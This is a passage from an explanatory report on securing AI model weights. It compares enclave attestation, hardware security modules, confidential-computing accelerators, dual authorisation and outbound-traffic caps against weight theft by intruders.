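The enclave's basic design does not include an accelerator either. If the enclave decrypts the weights and passes them through the host to an ordinary accelerator, an intruder on the host can copy the weights but does not get the data key.

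#### What attestation assumes

Help Net Security points out that the broker cannot tell whether a valid signature came from genuine hardware or from an attacker using a key extracted from a chip. An attacker with such a key could forge a report for an enclave that does not exist and receive the real data key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and OPAQUE refers to their work without claiming to have solved the problem.

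The developer also relies on the manufacturer to keep its certificate keys safe and to revoke the keys of compromised chips promptly, and on the processor to isolate the enclave properly. These are larger assumptions than an ordinary module requires, because a server processor is much more complicated and runs other people's programs beside the enclave.

Attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the broker will still release the key to it. The developer needs to review each version before adding it to the list, and to remove any version later found to have a flaw.

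According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the enclave's logic in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the exchange but don't check the accelerator's signatures, so developers still have to test the actual hardware after passing them all.

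### Decrypting in the accelerator

A model would run very slowly in a processor enclave alone, so its weights have to reach an accelerator. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for pairing a virtual machine in a processor enclave with an accelerator in confidential-computing mode. A key service must receive fresh evidence about both before it releases the model key, and must refuse if any evidence fails to match. The key must stay out of storage that the host can read, and the weights must stay encrypted whenever they are outside the protected virtual machine.

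This still lets plaintext weights pass through the enclave's part of the host's RAM on their way to the accelerator. Corvex (2026), which rents out computing power for AI, claims its product never puts plaintext weights in system RAM. It says the product creates the private key for the exchange in the accelerator's protected memory and decrypts the weights only there. These claims come from the company's announcement of a product in early availability, not from an independent test. Corvex also uses Intel's processor enclaves, so customers apparently still depend on the processor as well as the accelerator.

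Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to be independent of the processor. Their draft standard requires it to have a separate secure element for keys, which the host cannot read, and an identity key that the manufacturer writes into the chip. When encrypted weights arrive, the accelerator must follow a fixed order:

1. It blocks the host's access to the memory it is about to use.
2. It decrypts the weights and runs the model.
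3. It encrypts any data that it will export.
4. It restores the host's access to the exported data only after the encryption is complete.

The accelerator must block access to the weights before decrypting them, because otherwise an intruder could read them in the interval. The host must not be able to override this block, even with full administrative privileges.

#### Gaps in current accelerators

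According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a processor enclave. A flaw in the processor could therefore expose weights in the accelerator. Manufacturers also do not intend their confidential-computing features to withstand physical attacks, whereas the draft standard requires tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext, including the computing cores, the accelerator's memory and the small component that stores keys. The accelerator would have to detect tampering and might erase its secrets in response.

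Current designs also allow what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, which combine several permitted operations to extract data. Suppose an accelerator will multiply any input by a secret weight matrix with rows (2, 5) and (1, 3), and return the result. An intruder on the host sends (1, 0) and gets back (2, 5), then sends (0, 1) and gets back (1, 3). He now has the whole matrix, although signed code performed only two ordinary multiplications. Clulow's attack on PKCS #11 similarly combined permitted commands.

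One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved sequence. *Ascend-CC*, a 2024 research design that Thiergart and colleagues cite, does this and also removes the developer's need to trust the processor. Another remedy is to merge many operations into one program, check that the program cannot leak the weights, and have it return only the final result. This does not require the manufacturer's help but may take the developer more work. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether either remedy would be practical for training, running and studying models.

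#### More than one chip

A model with 2.1 TB of weights needs at least 27 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. Each must meet the conditions for key release, because an intruder who controls one can read its share of the weights. The accelerators also exchange data while the model runs, so the draft standard requires them to authenticate each other and encrypt their links.

Developers often use several kinds of chip. In the undated newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic trains and runs models on chips from Google, AWS and NVIDIA, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. If a developer releases the same model to both protected and unprotected accelerators, an intruder will prefer the unprotected copy.

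Cloud companies are still extending protection across whole systems. CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, announced in October 2026 that customers could encrypt stored data under keys in their own hardware security modules and require attestation before releasing secrets. Protection for models in use was still partly planned, and CoreWeave said it intended to extend NVIDIA's newest confidential computing to processors, accelerators and the links between them, starting with selected machines.

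### Running signed code in the module

The broker is a weak point when a key is released to an enclave. If the broker is an ordinary server that receives the data key in plaintext and then encrypts it for the enclave, an intruder on that server can copy the key from memory. The developer has fewer machines to protect, but still has to protect the broker.

The module could do the encryption instead, but it must reject an intruder's public key. The trusted-key rule in PKCS #11 ensures this, but an enclave creates a new key pair at every launch, so the security officer would have to approve each one.

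nShield's signed programs offer a way around this. Such a program would take the wrapped data key and the attestation report, check the report, unwrap the data key and encrypt it under the enclave's public key. The plaintext data key would then exist only in the module and the enclave. Speed would not be a problem, since the program processes a few kilobytes per model.

However, the developer would be putting complicated new code into the most sensitive device it owns. Attestation reports and certificates have complex formats, and a bug in the code that reads them could let an intruder through. The program would also depend on the host to deliver current lists of revoked certificates, so it should check the signature and date on each list and refuse to work with an old one.

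Anyone who can sign a new version of the program could make it return the data key in plaintext, so the signing key needs a quorum at least as strong as the long-term key's. Developers could keep the signing key offline, because they would need it only when the program changes.

The signed program could also decrypt the weights itself and keep the data key in the module, but this has the same drawbacks as the bulk channel.

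### What guidance asks of developers

In 2024, NSA and its partner agencies recommended storing keys in a hardware security module and limiting access to the weights to a few privileged users under two-person control. They also suggested keeping the weights in a separate, highly restricted part of the network or "using an HSM", and irretrievably deleting keys when a process that exposes them ends. They did not specify which machine should decrypt the weights, so a developer could follow the advice and still put the data key in host memory every time a model starts.

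RAND defines security levels for increasingly capable attackers. Its 2024 report called for much more investment than developers seemed likely to make by default, arguing that someone with the weights has a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse them. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, which RAND expects a developer could introduce within six to twelve months.

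Level 5 concerns the most capable states and will take longer. Current best practice does not reach that level, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on requirements that developers have to plan years ahead, such as new buildings and chips. The standard's website still gives the version as 0.1 after an update on 4 June (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About*).

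#### Two people for each key

The draft standard requires dual authorisation for privileged operations, especially those involving protected models or their keys. Each developer decides which operations to include. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian vetted at the highest of five levels. Thiergart and colleagues would accept either "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows", so a developer could comply with nShield's card shares or with signed approvals. The two methods differ in what a firmware flaw can bypass.

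A three-of-five card set involves enough people but does not by itself guarantee that at least one of those people is a custodian, because the module treats all five cards alike. The developer could give every card to a custodian, or it could wrap each data key twice, using one key loaded with the custodians' cards and another loaded with a different group's cards. The second option would require both groups to decrypt a model, much as PTI requires people from different roles.

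Thiergart and colleagues do not ask two people to approve every use of a key inside an accelerator. Requiring this would hardly be workable, since accelerators restart at all hours. Dual authorisation seems better suited to changing the list of approved code, releasing an archived model or moving weights to another site. Attestation can handle routine restarts without anyone present, but the long-term key then stays loaded, so a flaw in the approved code would be dangerous at any time.

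Developers who want accelerators with these features have to ask for them early. Thiergart and colleagues advise putting the requirements into purchase contracts while the manufacturer is still designing the chip, then testing a sample on delivery. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time.

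### What the long-term key still protects

Suppose an intruder has reached the plaintext weights of one running model but can neither extract the module's long-term key nor misuse it. If the developer has ten other models in its archive, each encrypted with its own data key, he still cannot decrypt them, old backups, or any encrypted drives he has stolen. This seems to be the clearest benefit of the module, because a developer may have many more stored copies than running ones.

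The module can also log each release. NVIDIA requires an audit record of attestation and key release that leaves out the keys and weights. After a break-in, the developer can use this record to identify which data keys had left the module. DigiNotar lacked such a record. The log does not show whether someone copied a key after its release, so the developer has to treat every model whose key was released as exposed.

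Revoking access prevents only later key releases. OPAQUE's specification lets a model's developer revoke access if the agreed conditions change, but an enclave that already has the data key does not need to request it again until it restarts. To end access immediately, the developer would have to stop the machine or include code in the enclave that erases the key and weights when an approval expires.

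#### Terabytes against 32 bytes

If the intruder can reach the weights but not the data key, the time he needs to copy them out depends on the cap on outbound traffic that Thiergart and colleagues propose. They have not set a figure, so the table uses three illustrative caps. The time is the model's size divided by the cap. The compressed model uses four bits per parameter instead of sixteen, and a thief might accept some loss of quality to get the smaller size.

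| Outbound cap | Full model, 2.1 TB | Compressed model, 525 GB | Data key, 32 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 24 days | 6 days | 32 microseconds |
| 10 MB per second | 2.4 days | 15 hours | 3.2 microseconds |
| 100 MB per second | 5.8 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.32 microseconds |

An intruder needs days or weeks to copy out the weights at 1 MB per second, which gives the developer time to notice, but he can copy out a data key almost instantly. If the data key stays inside an enclave, an accelerator or the module, he has to copy out the weights themselves, even if he can read them once they are decrypted.

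The cap must also leave room for the model's ordinary output. Text takes about four bytes per token, so 1 MB per second would carry about 250,000 tokens per second, enough for a large internal service. Video or large research datasets would need more. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that must leave, and they suggest processing results inside the isolated network to reduce the traffic.

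Keeping copies of the model at several sites weakens the protection. If five sites each have a cap of 1 MB per second, an intruder who controls all five can take a fifth of the file from each and finish in about five days. The developer should therefore set the caps based on their total across all sites. It should also watch for slow theft, since a transfer that used only a tenth of one site's cap would take eight months but might look like ordinary traffic.

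### The case for protecting weights where they run

Critics of a module-centred design can argue that it protects the wrong thing. The long-term key may be in use for a few minutes, while a popular model's plaintext weights remain in memory for months, so a capable intruder will go after the weights. Card ceremonies also take time that the developer could spend isolating accelerators, restricting the code they run or capping outbound traffic.

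VentureBeat makes a similar case for NVIDIA's Rubin hardware, which encrypts data across a whole rack. It argues that companies spend up to $500 million training a model and then put the weights in shared data centres where the cloud provider can inspect them. An HSM in the customer's own office would not prevent that inspection once the provider's machines had decrypted the weights, but hardware encryption with attestation might.

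VentureBeat cites less persuasive statistics from an IBM survey, in which 13% of organisations reported breaches of AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Most of the victims had apparently neglected simpler measures, so the figures are little help in deciding whether to invest next in a module or a better accelerator.

For a model in constant use, the critics seem to be right about priorities. If an intruder can read the weights on the host, a stronger quorum on the long-term key does not stop him from copying them. But an attested accelerator still needs something to store its model's key and control its release, and a module can do both. The accelerator also does not protect an archived model or a drive stolen in transit.

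A developer whose accelerators lack confidential computing can buy a module now to protect its archived weights, but anyone who controls the host will still be able to read the running weights. Isolating the host machines and capping their outbound traffic would probably reduce the risk of theft more than adding cardholders would.
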